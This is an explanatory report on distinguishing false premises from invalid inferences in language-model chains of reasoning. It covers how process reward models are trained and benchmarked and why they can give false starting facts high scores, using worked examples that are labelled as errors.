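# Checking the premises, not only the inferences, in AI chains of reasoning

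## What counts as a premise and what counts as an inference

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes, step by step, as it works toward an answer. Researchers first got these chains by asking for them in the prompt. Current reasoning models produce them without being prompted to, as Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Chain Breaks*, and a single chain can run to more than a hundred steps. Developers use the chains in training, where a second model may score each step, and they also use programs to check finished chains for mistakes. Much of this scoring and checking tests whether a step follows from what came before it. A chain can pass that test at every step and still reach a false conclusion because it started from a false premise.

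Measuring how often this happens requires distinguishing a chain's starting claims from the claims inferred from them. This is easier in textbook examples than in real chains, which are messier.

### Steps, premises and inferences

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the material into a query (the question plus any documents that come with it), a chain and an answer. The chain must be cut into steps before it can be scored, but researchers have no agreed way to do this. Some cut at every sentence, some cut at blank lines, and some use another model to make the cuts. Chen and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and sort the steps by function, such as setting up the problem, retrieving a fact, computing, or checking earlier work. Many steps, such as "Let us consider this approach", are neither true nor false, so the discussion below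 leaves them out.

A premise is a claim that a chain of reasoning relies on but does not derive. Given premises come from the question, the user or an attached document, and recalled premises come from the model's memory. An inference is the move from premises and earlier steps to a new claim.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a collection of model-written chains in which people labelled every step. One example from the paper shows why the distinction matters. The question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, so its answer is "Texas". Texas actually has roughly 30 million. The Texas figure is a false recalled premise, but the comparison is correct, since 39.53 is more than 39.24.

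Logicians distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. It gives an example that is valid but not sound: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The Texas argument is also valid but not sound, though less obviously. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion by luck, but a sound argument always has one.

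The REVEAL annotators kept the two questions apart by treating them as separate jobs. For the first job they judged each inference as if every outside fact in the chain were true. For the second they compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The comparison of Texas with California passes the first job, and the Texas figure should fail the second. (The chains in the collection turned out to fail on facts far more often than on logic.)

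Inferences in ordinary language often fall short of strict validity. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. These premises make it likely, but not certain, that she is going for an evening run, and the paper supposes that a model might give this conclusion a probability of 0.85. For inferences of this sort, "valid" has to mean that the premises, if true, would support the conclusion as strongly as the chain implies.

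Papers on language models also use the logical terms "validity" and "soundness" loosely. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, conflates the two by explaining validity as a matter of whether the chain is a sound line of reasoning. You et al. call a chain "hard-sound" when every derived claim follows with certainty from the claims before it. They take the truth of the starting claims for granted, so a logician would call this property validity. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja et al. (2025) compute a "soundness score" from the share of steps before the final answer that are free of errors, which leaves open whether the answer follows from those steps. A high soundness score in one of these last two papers is therefore no evidence of a high one in the other.

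### Grounding

Correcting the Texas figure requires grounding rather than rereading the chain. Grounding is support for a claim in an identified source outside the chain. It is different from truth and may be weaker. Jacovi and colleagues manually checked 40 steps for which their Wikipedia search had found no support, and 21 were true.

Lee and Hockenmaier use "groundedness" more narrowly, for truth according to the query. Their example is the false sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the query gives 1955 as the year of his death, the sentence is ungrounded. If earlier steps in the chain state that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is invalid, because those steps lead to 1955. Their example does not cover the case where neither the query nor the earlier steps mention Einstein's death and the model has recalled the wrong date. Nothing in the query or the chain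 then contradicts the sentence, and the true date would have no more support. This is usually the case when a recalled premise is false.

### Four errors in one chain

Suppose someone asks a model, "A museum opened its Hubble gallery 15 years after the space telescope's launch. How long had the gallery been open in 2025?" The launch was in 1990, so the gallery opened in 2005 and the answer is 20 years. The model writes the following:

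| Step | Text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992. | False premise (recalled). The year was 1990. |
| 2 | The gallery opened 12 years after that. | Misreported given premise. The question has 15. |
| 3 | So the gallery opened in 2004. | Propagated error. The addition is right, and both inputs are wrong. |
| 4 | So by 2025 it had been open for 31 years. | Invalid inference. From 2004 to 2025 is 21 years. |

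The wrong launch date comes from an example in Chen and colleagues, where the model's next step, subtracting 1992 from 2025, is logically sound. In the museum chain, a checker needs an outside source to find the error in step 1, the question itself to find the one in step 2, and a calculator to find the one in step 4. Correcting steps 1 and 2 also corrects step 3, which is a propagated error, meaning a false step that follows validly from an earlier false one. If the model had subtracted correctly in step 4, its answer of 21 years would also have been a propagated error.

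A given premise can also be false in the question itself. If the museum's records showed that the gallery opened 20 years after the launch, a model that correctly copied "15 years" from the question would be relying on a false premise, and comparing the chain with the question would not reveal the error.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of chains that reason over supplied passages, describes misreporting and bad inference in more detail. A step misreports a passage when it contradicts an explicit statement in it or attaches a detail from it to the wrong person or thing. Faulty inferences include treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one and asserting as certain what the premises make only possible. Pham, Le and Luu derived these categories by clustering a model's free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 faulty steps. In questions taken from logic exams, at least 98%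 of the errors were failures of reasoning; in questions that required combining facts from several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence. The distinction between premises and inferences therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how models fail, although the two sets of questions invite different mistakes.

Errors can also cancel out. If the model had misread "15 years" as 13, step 3 would have put the opening in 2005, the correct year, from two false premises. In the human-labelled part of GRACE, 49.5% of the chains with at least one flawed step still reached the right final answer. Pham and colleagues picked these chains because AI judges disagreed about them, so the share among ordinary chains may be different. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that the premises are correct because the final answer is.

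Some papers also use "premise" for steps that the model derived. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. Step 3 of the museum chain is then a premise of step 4, although the model derived it. The same paper calls a propagated error an "accumulation error". Mishra and colleagues go further and call every step short of the final answer a premise. The premise errors reported in such papers therefore include mistakes in derived steps, which are not premises in the sense defined above.

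### Where the distinction blurs

One sample chain in Jacovi and colleagues' paper is about whether peaches would be useful to a black widow. The model writes that the black widow is a spider and that peaches are fruit, and concludes that the spider could use them. Jacovi and colleagues mark the conclusion as an error of logic, and it does not follow from the stated premises. But the error could equally be a false premise that the model never wrote down, perhaps that spiders eat fruit.

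People often leave premises out, usually without harm. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" seems fine as it stands, though some logicians insist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it contains the implicit premise that all bachelors are unmarried. When the missing premise is false, writing it down changes what is wrong with the argument. A teaching page from Lander University gives the example "You'll do fine, just follow your heart", which needs the premise that everyone who follows their heart does fine. Adding that premise turns an invalid argument into a valid but unsound one. Researchers have no common policy on how to classify a missing premise. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about images, counts it as a reasoning error. Mishra and colleagues hold that when a model's premises are all correct but its conclusion is wrong, the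 underlying fault is that some premises are missing.

A misremembered formula raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model writes, "The area of a circle is 2πr. The radius is 3, so the area is about 18.8." The formula is the one for circumference, but the arithmetic is correct, so this is a false premise followed by a valid inference. Now suppose the model writes only, "The radius is 3, so the area is about 18.8." The text now contains a true given premise and a conclusion that does not follow from it, though the model's confusion may well be the same. Taxonomies also differ over the first version. *MMErroR* counts an incorrect formula as a failure of knowledge, while *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) puts invented theorems under "logic breakdown", along with circular reasoning.

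A true rule can also be applied to the wrong case. A triangle has sides of 3 and 4 with an angle of 60 degrees between them, and a model uses Pythagoras's theorem to conclude that the third side is 5, when it is about 3.6. The theorem is true and the measurements are correct, but the theorem holds only for right-angled triangles. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, classes this error as "theorem misapplication", separate from "unjustified assumption". *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) calls applying a theorem without establishing its conditions a "Hidden Assumption", which suggests a premise rather than an inference.

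Such cases are common in law. Mishra and colleagues describe a woman called Marla whose legal home depends on whether she means to stay in Denver indefinitely. Many models place her legal home in Montana because her program lasts only two years, but legally her vague plans are enough to make it Denver. These models may have both the rule and the facts right and still misapply the rule. Mishra and colleagues list the incorrect application of a legal rule as a premise-level error, which is consistent with their broad use of "premise".

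### What the Tortoise said

The reason these cases are hard to sort is older than computers. In 1895 the Oxford logician Lewis Carroll, better known for *Alice in Wonderland*, published the dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in the journal *Mind*. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the dialogue, no one responded in print while Carroll was alive; philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

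The Tortoise takes a small argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but declines to accept Z, because it has not yet accepted that A and B lead to Z. Achilles therefore asks it to grant another claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has Achilles write it down with the others, and asks why A, B and C together should oblige it to accept Z. Achilles then has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He adds E after that. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has filled most of a notebook and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

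The usual lesson, as in Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox*, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. A rule is something we follow. If we add it as a premise, we need another rule to use it.

Carroll's argument was a good one, so the added premise C was true. A bad argument can also be made valid by adding a premise, but then the added premise is false. The conclusion of the peach chain follows rigorously if we add "If a black widow is a spider and peaches are a fruit, then a black widow would have use for peaches." This replaces the bad inference with a false "if-then" premise.

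The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls the inserted sentence the associated conditional and notes that it is always available. If a critic inserts it everywhere, all arguments become equally good as logic, and the critic can fault only their premises. No argument would then count as a fallacy, which Govier considers absurd. A practical objection is that many different premises would fill the same gap ("spiders eat fruit", "every animal has use for every fruit"), and refuting one does not refute the argument, because someone can always propose another.

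Any count of premise errors therefore depends on how errors are classified. A sufficiently charitable reader can treat every error as a premise error, while other definitions reduce the count to zero. *AutoData* (2026), a system for choosing training text, uses instructions that count only inferences, not recalled facts, as reasoning steps and define an error as an invalid step. By that standard, a document of false facts and valid deductions would contain no reasoning errors.

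### The classification rule

The rest of this report classifies errors by the wording of the chain. A false claim is a premise error if the model wrote it down and did not derive it from anything earlier in the chain. This covers recalled premises, false given premises and misreported ones. A derived claim is an inference error if it does not follow from the premises and steps that the model wrote or received. The reader may supply an unstated premise only when it is true and no competent person would dispute it, as with Juan the bachelor, and may never supply a false one to rescue an inference. An error that carries into later steps counts only once, at its source. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a similar convention. If a model falsely claims to hear a dog bark and later picks an answer on that basis, the later step gets the same error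 type as the original mistake.

Under this rule, the peach chain contains an inference error. The wrong circle formula is a premise error if the model writes it out and an inference error otherwise. The triangle case contains an inference error, unless the model wrote that the triangle had a right angle, which would misreport a given premise. Marla's case also becomes an inference error if the model inferred her intentions from the length of the program, though Mishra and colleagues would classify it differently.

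Under this rule, a step that relies on an unstated false belief counts as a bad inference, so the count of premise errors will tend to understate how often false beliefs cause errors. The alternative is to guess which premises the model had in mind, but as the Tortoise's notebook shows, it is always possible to add another.

Even with a clear rule, people disagree about where a chain first goes wrong. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators independently marked 18 chains. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a chain contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement. In the museum chain, moving the first error by two steps turns a false premise into a propagated one. Differences of a few percentage points between studies of premise errors therefore mean little.

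## How step-level rewards are trained, and why false premises can score well

Step scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to score the correctness of each step in a chain. Whether a PRM gives a false premise a low score depends largely on its training labels, and the cheapest way to make those labels misses many false premises.

### From steps to a chain score

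A PRM takes in the question and the chain up to the current step, and puts out a score for that step. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, write the general form as

rₜ = PRM(question, steps 1 to t − 1, step t)

where rₜ is usually a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that step t is correct. No outside source enters the formula. If step t is a recalled premise, such as the year of the Hubble telescope's launch, the question and the earlier steps will often contain nothing to compare it with. The PRM may still give it a low score, because developers build PRMs from ordinary language models, which have absorbed many facts. But then one model's memory is checking another's, and the two may well share the same mistakes.

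Each step in the training data has a label y, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, apply to the steps of a chain:

loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

For a step with label 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss doesn't depend on why the step received that label. If false premises are labeled 1 in the training data, the PRM learns to score such premises highly.

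To compare whole chains, developers need one number per chain. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores together, which gives the probability that every step is correct. The main alternative is to take the lowest step score:

chain score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, or chain score = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The choice made little difference in their tests. When the PRM picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem, its picks were correct for 78.2% of the problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. The product slightly penalises long chains, since every extra step multiplies the score by a number below 1.

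In a single case the choice can matter. Suppose a model answers the museum question (a gallery opened 15 years after Hubble's launch; how long had it been open in 2025?) and its only independent mistake is the launch date:

| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
| The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992. | 0.93 |
| The gallery opened 15 years after that. | 0.98 |
| So the gallery opened in 2007. | 0.97 |
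| So by 2025 it had been open for 18 years. | 0.96 |

The product is 0.85 and the minimum is 0.93. Suppose a second chain starts from the true date, 1990, with a score of 0.95. It has the same scores on the next three steps, reaches the right answer of 20 years, and adds a line checking the subtraction, which scores 0.94. Its product is 0.81 and its minimum is 0.94. The false chain ranks higher by product and the true one ranks higher by minimum, but the margins are so thin that either result is close to chance. A low score on the 1992 step would have ranked the true chain higher under both rules.

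### How developers use the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N: sample N chains for a question and keep the one with the highest chain score. Majority voting needs no PRM and returns the most common answer. Weighted voting combines the two by adding up the scores behind each answer:

total(a) = sum of the chain scores of all chains that end in answer a

Suppose three of five chains start from 1992 and answer 18 years, while two start from 1990 and answer 20. Majority voting returns 18. If the PRM gives the 1992 chains 0.4 each and the others 0.8, the totals are 1.2 and 1.6, and weighted voting returns 20. If the PRM gives all five chains 0.8, the totals are 2.4 and 1.6, and weighted voting returns 18, the same as majority voting. A PRM that scores true and false starting facts alike therefore does little harm in a vote. Best-of-N lacks this protection because it picks a single chain using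 score differences unrelated to the facts.

Developers also use step scores as rewards in training. Wang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving the model a reward at the end of each step. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewards from an outcome model, which scores only the whole solution, gave 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards clearly can help, but if a false premise gets a high score, the model learns to write it more often.

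### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people label the steps in solutions to problems from MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions.

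Stopping at the first error marks the source of a mistake and leaves the errors that follow from it unlabelled, which is useful for studying premises. The choice of solutions is less useful. To get more out of each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer. PRM800K therefore contains many mistakes that changed the answer and probably few false steps that left it unchanged.

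The labels worked well for mathematics. In the 2024 version of the paper by Lightman and colleagues, using the PRM to pick the best of 1,860 solutions solved 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM also did better on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 72.9% compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. But human labelling is expensive, so other groups soon looked for a substitute.

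### Labels from continuations

Wang and colleagues found one that needs only the right final answer. To label a step, they have a second model, the completer, write N continuations from that step to the end of the problem. They then count how many reach the right answer. If that number is c, the two possible labels are

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

They set N to 8 and trained their PRM on hard labels. The method defines a good step as one that could lead to the correct answer. No person or model assesses what the step claims.

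A slightly different museum question shows how a false premise can score well: "A museum opened its Hubble gallery 15 years after the telescope's launch. Was the gallery open by the end of 2010?" The gallery opened in 2005, so the answer is yes. A chain begins with "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992", and the completer continues it eight times. Six continuations add 15 to 1992, get 2007 and answer yes. The other two answer no, one because it adds 25 by mistake and the other because it misreads the question as asking whether the gallery opened during 2010. Since 6 of 8 continuations reach the correct answer, the first step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. The false launch date therefore enters the training data as a good step, and the two failures that lowered its soft label were not caused by the date.

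The same sentence would get a different soft label under the original question, which asked how long the gallery had been open. Suppose seven continuations use 1992 and answer 18, while the eighth corrects the launch year to 1990 and answers 20. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1 because one continuation reached the correct answer.

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses can also give a bad step a hard label of 1. If the step leaves the completer guessing blindly among four options, the chance that at least one of eight guesses is right, which would make the label 1, is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

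Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried several stricter thresholds and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend counting a single success as enough. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on writing software tests that reveal bugs, uses a higher threshold, requiring a score of at least 0.5 for a first step. The 1992 step, with 6 successes out of 8, would pass that too. When people checked 450 of that project's step labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%.

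Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. They also used each PRM to pick the best of eight solutions.

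| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRM trained on continuation labels was the worst of the three at finding errors but the best at picking answers, though majority voting picked answers better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 grades only the final answer, so a PRM can score higher by accepting them.

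Zhang and colleagues then tested PRMs on only the solutions that had a right answer and a false step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels found the wrong step in an average of 3.8% of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. The best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 58.1%. For its training data, they kept only solutions where a judging model and the continuations agreed on where the error was. The 1992 chain in the yes-or-no question also has a right answer and a false step, so it is the type of solution on which continuation labels are weakest.

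Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also conclude that a continuation label measures how well the reasoning goes after a step, not whether the step itself is correct. The label is closer to a forecast, which affects how to combine the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on continuations, the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum of all the step scores, since multiplying several forecasts of the same event makes little sense.

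*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a correct step in terms of the final answer. It points out that earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, and proposes two axioms under which the final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. A step is therefore correct if it appears in at least one solution with the right answer. By that definition, "The Hubble telescope went into space in 1992" is a correct step in the yes-or-no question.

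### The usual definition of a wrong step

Most researchers use a more sensible definition of a wrong step, which already covers false premises. Jia and colleagues call a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Lightman and colleagues told labellers that an acceptable step must be correct. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists factual errors among the grounds for marking a step "BAD". A labeller who applied any of these criteria perfectly would reject 1992, so PRMs may seem to need no special treatment for premises.

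Labellers need to know the facts to follow the instructions. A competition mathematics problem states nearly all the facts needed to solve it, and the rest are mostly standard theorems and formulas, which a trained labeller knows or can test on a few numbers. A question in history, law or medicine states far fewer. The museum question gives the 15 years, but the solver has to recall the launch date, and a labeller who believed the same wrong date would mark the false step correct. The definition covers this error, but the labelling procedure often cannot detect it.

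VersaPRM, for example, is a PRM for subjects beyond mathematics. To build its training data, Zeng and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They had a small model write 84,098 chains and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, look for the first bad step in each. The larger model had the right answer in its prompt but could not look anything up. When Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with it on 83% of the chains it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. They estimate that about 75% of the chains have correct labels, which they consider comparable to PRM800K.

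They also removed the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, and agreement on the passed chains fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed both at once, the test cannot show which mattered more, but it suggests that the labelling model may have relied heavily on the answer. Knowing the right answer helps to expose a false premise that led to a wrong answer, but not one that left the final answer correct.

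Some training schemes do not consider whether the starting facts are true. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) generate logic problems with a symbolic program, insert an error into a correct chain, and usually confirm the error by testing that the new conclusion cannot be derived from the starting facts and earlier steps. The program stipulates the starting facts, so the labels do not depend on whether those facts are true of the world. This is reasonable for logic benchmarks, where the premises are given, and the resulting process reward model raised the average best-of-8 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.528 to 0.591. Checkers that use entailment tests have a similar limitation. Pala and colleagues sort errors into mathematical mistakes and inconsistencies with the question, the earlier steps or established constraints,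 but a misremembered date fits neither category well.

Definitions of a correct step can also require more than truth. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, whereas ProcessBench faults a missing justification only when it undermines the solution. In one of *LeanPRM*'s examples, a step relies on a true fact about divisibility but is labeled "incorrect" because its formal translation names a library theorem in a form the proof checker rejects. Because definitions differ, two PRMs with equal scores on "step correctness" may have learned quite different things.

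If missing facts are a serious problem for PRMs, those trained on mathematics should help less in other subjects, and they do. Zeng and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K, a mathematics dataset, for weighted voting over 16 chains per question. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by less than 0.4 in law, history and philosophy. Another possible explanation is that the PRM's training data contained no legal arguments.

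VersaPRM partly supports the more mundane explanation. After training on the multi-subject labels, and without access to any outside source, it improved on majority voting by 7.9% in law, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics PRM. Training on varied subjects also beat training on the same number of mathematics chains from the same benchmark. So a PRM can learn to score chains outside mathematics using its own knowledge. Zeng and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from catching false premises rather than bad inferences, and their training and test questions all came from the same benchmark.

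### What PRMBench covers

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on different types of error separately. To build it, Song, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a chosen type of mistake. The benchmark has 6,216 problems in nine categories. The scores below, which combine performance on correct and faulty steps, are for human testers and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest open PRM in the study.

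| Category | What the PRM must recognise | PRM | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back on itself | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A step that contradicts established truth | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A theory that holds elsewhere but not here | 72.2 | 81.3 |
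| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing premise or condition | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | A nearly true claim with a subtle change | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Different solutions that are all correct | 99.4 | 96.2 |

Several categories involve false statements, and the PRM does fairly well on them. It trails people by 11 points when a statement is plainly false, but by 21 when a premise is missing. The Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on continuation labels, scored 49.4 on empirical soundness and 47.0 overall, the lowest overall score of the open PRMs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

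The more lasting limitation is the subject matter. Every problem is based on a competition mathematics problem, so "established truth" means mathematical truth, which a capable PRM can often derive, unlike the launch date of a telescope. A high score for empirical soundness is therefore good evidence that a PRM will detect a false trigonometric identity, but much weaker evidence that it will detect a false date.

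### PRO-Step: scoring steps against evidence

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, September 2026) applies PRMs to questions where recalled facts matter most. The model can search Wikipedia in the middle of a chain and read three passages per search, which is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. A step can therefore fail because the inference is bad or because the passages do not support what it claims. Kim and colleagues trained a PRM to check for both kinds of failure.

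Kim and colleagues started with 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and sampled 16 chains for each. Another model, QwQ-32B, then marked each of the resulting 109,664 steps good or bad and gave a reason. They instructed it not to use its own knowledge and to treat claims missing from the retrieved passages as hallucinations. Under that rule, a step that gives the date as "1992" is bad unless a passage gives that date, and the same goes for a step that gives the correct date, "1990", from memory. The labels therefore measure grounding in the passages, which is a stricter and safer test than truth as long as the passages are reliable. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they kept the labels after the first error, since a model can recover from a bad search by making a better one. They used these labels to train an 8-billion-parameter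 PRM that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

#### Reranking

For the first test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 128 chains for each of 500 questions from three collections. Kim and colleagues compared their PRM with VersaPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a mathematics PRM from Zhang and colleagues. They measured F1, which here means the word overlap between the chosen answer and the reference answer.

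Under best-of-N selection, the mathematics PRM and VersaPRM both got worse as the pool grew from 1 chain to 128, and they often fell below majority voting. The new PRM stayed within 0.2 points of majority voting on PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and beat it by 4.9 on HotpotQA. Under weighted voting it improved as the pool grew. With all 128 chains, the F1 scores were:

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
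|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 43.9 | 54.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted voting, VersaPRM | 43.4 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| Weighted voting, PRO-Step's PRM | 46.5 | 59.5 | 50.8 |

Best-of-N can choose worse answers when it has more chains to choose from. Suppose 2% of chains are wrong but score higher than any correct chain, perhaps because their reasoning is fluent but starts from an invented fact. The chance that a pool contains at least one such chain is 15% with 8 chains and 92% with 128, and whenever it does, best-of-N picks one. In a weighted vote, such a chain adds only its own score to the total for its answer. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that the older PRMs reward coherent reasoning without checking it against evidence, so a larger pool gives them more fabrications that sound plausible.

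The experiment does not quite prove that explanation, because the new PRM was trained on chains in this format, with searches and passages, and the other two were not. It was also trained on questions from HotpotQA, where its lead over majority voting is largest. Its leads of 2.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.6 on PopQA are better evidence that the skill carries over, because its training included no questions from either. Training a second PRM on the same chains, with labels for logic alone, would have given a cleaner comparison.

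#### Training

Kim and colleagues next used the PRM to train the model that writes the chains. For each question they grew a tree of possible chains, trying up to three next steps at each point. They gave each step s the value

V(s) = Q(s) + 0.3 × r(s)

where r(s) is the PRM's verdict, 1 or 0, and Q(s) is the average reward of the chains that pass through s. That reward depends mainly on the F1 of the final answers, with a discount for length. Whenever two alternative next steps differed enough in value, the better one became the "chosen" step and the other the "rejected" step. After filtering, this left 15,877 pairs from 2,866 questions.

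Training then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write chosen steps and less likely to write rejected ones. For a chosen step w and a rejected step l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a step, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ is the logistic function. The parameter β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

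Across five question-answering benchmarks, the trained model's answers exactly matched the reference 34.5% of the time, with an average F1 of 44.1. Search-R1, which learns only from final answers, reached 32.0% and 40.7. StepSearch, which also uses step rewards, reached 33.2% and 42.0. The difference in exact matches between StepSearch and the trained model is within the margin of error.

The most informative comparison builds the pairs from final answers only, without the PRM's verdict. Exact matches drop from 34.5% to 32.7%, and F1 from 44.1 to 41.9. But the gain from including the verdict depends on its weight. The 34.5% result used a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, exact matches were 31.4%, lower than with no PRM at all, and with a weight of 1 they were 33.4%. Kim and colleagues report these results on the same five benchmarks, so the 1.8-point gain is for the best of the three weights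 they tried.

The PRM made a larger difference to how the model reached its correct answers. It reduced the share of correct-answer chains with at least one flawed intermediate step from 40.3% to 26.8%, while the number of correct answers rose slightly, from 447 to 474 out of 1,500. In one of the paper's examples, a rival system confuses the film director Vernon Sewell with a John Sewell and immediately answers from the wrong man's details. The PRO-Step model keeps searching until it finds the right Sewell, as one would want from a reward that covers premises. ReasonRAG, another system with step rewards, had an even lower share of flawed chains, 21.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant and it answered fewer questions correctly.

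These figures are somewhat circular because QwQ-32B produced both the PRM's training labels and the evaluation's labels for which steps were flawed. It was given the correct answer when labelling the training data. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps under the same rules, and the two models agreed on 81% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. Agreement was high on answers (kappa 0.82) and moderate on searches (0.52).

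On separate reasoning steps, the two labelling models agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.12). These steps make up 0.5% of the PRM's training labels, because most steps in these chains end in a search or an answer. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the others used models with 3 and 8 billion, all far smaller than the leading systems. PRO-Step is therefore decent evidence that a PRM trained to look at the evidence chooses better chains when a model can search. It is much weaker evidence about a model that reasons for a hundred steps from memory, because almost all of those steps would be separate reasoning steps.

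## How chain checkers treat the starting claims

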